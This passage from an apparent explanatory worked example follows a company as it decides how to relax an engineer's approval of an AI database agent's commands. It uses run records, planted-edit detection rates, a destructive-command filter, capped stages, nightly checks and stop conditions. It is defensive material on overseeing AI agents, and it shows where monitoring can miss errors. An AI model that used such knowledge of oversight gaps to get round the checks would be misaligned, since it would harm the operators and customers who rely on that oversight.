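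Next, it works out how much of the record it can use. It tests the commands that the engineer refused or changed on a copy of the database, and none of them destroys anything. To be cautious, it still excludes those 40 runs, which leaves 960. Its staff find 18 of 20 planted edits, so the detection probability could be as low as 72%. Multiplying 960 by 0.72 gives about 690 runs. (This assumes that the model never changed and that the tasks were varied enough to treat as independent.)

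The company bases its prior confidence on a filter that blocks destructive commands. The filter's supplier has records of 50 similar installations, and in 41 of them no destructive command got through. That suggests a prior of 82%, for which the horizon equals the past record, so the company caps the next stage at 690 runs. If the right prior were 72%, the cap would be 345.

At the planned volume, the agent would complete 690 runs in two days, before anyone was likely to notice a subtle error. The company therefore limits it to 23 runs a day for 30 days and compares the database with the intended changes every night. Approvals cost about $6 of the engineer's time per run, so skipping them saves $4,140 over the stage, compared with at most about $1,000 in expected losses. If a loss would exceed about $83,000, the company would do better to keep the engineer's approvals.

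The engineer still approves each command that deletes a whole table or closes a customer's account. These commands are too rare for the record to cover, and skipping approval for them would save very little time.

Before the stage begins, the company writes down what would end it:

| What happens | What the company does |
|---|---|
| The agent destroys live data | Restores approval for every command and abandons the 82% prior |
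| The filter blocks six or more commands that would have destroyed data | Pauses the agent and looks for a common cause |
| The nightly check misses a planted edit | Pauses the agent and stops counting runs since the last successful test |
| The model, its tools or its tasks change | Restores approval until there is evidence that the change did no harm |

The threshold of six allows for chance, as the FAA does with small airlines. The first 1,000 runs contained no destructive commands, which puts the upper bound on their rate at 3 in 1,000. At that rate, 690 runs would produce about two such commands, and the chance of six or more would be 2%.

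If the stage ends without a loss, the company has 1,380 usable runs and can allow another 1,380. If it doubled each month, it would pass 10,000 runs in the fifth month. Across all the stages, the chance of a loss is at most 18%, which was the original doubt about the prior, so the expected cost is at most about $3,600.

That limit assumes that a good agent never destroys data. If a good agent does so once in 100,000 runs, the risk rises by less than one percentage point in the first stage but by about ten points in the fifth, which has 11,040 runs. Before the later stages, the company would need separate evidence that the rate is closer to one in a million, for example from testing the filter against many more destructive commands. Without that evidence, it should stop doubling or set a larger harm budget.
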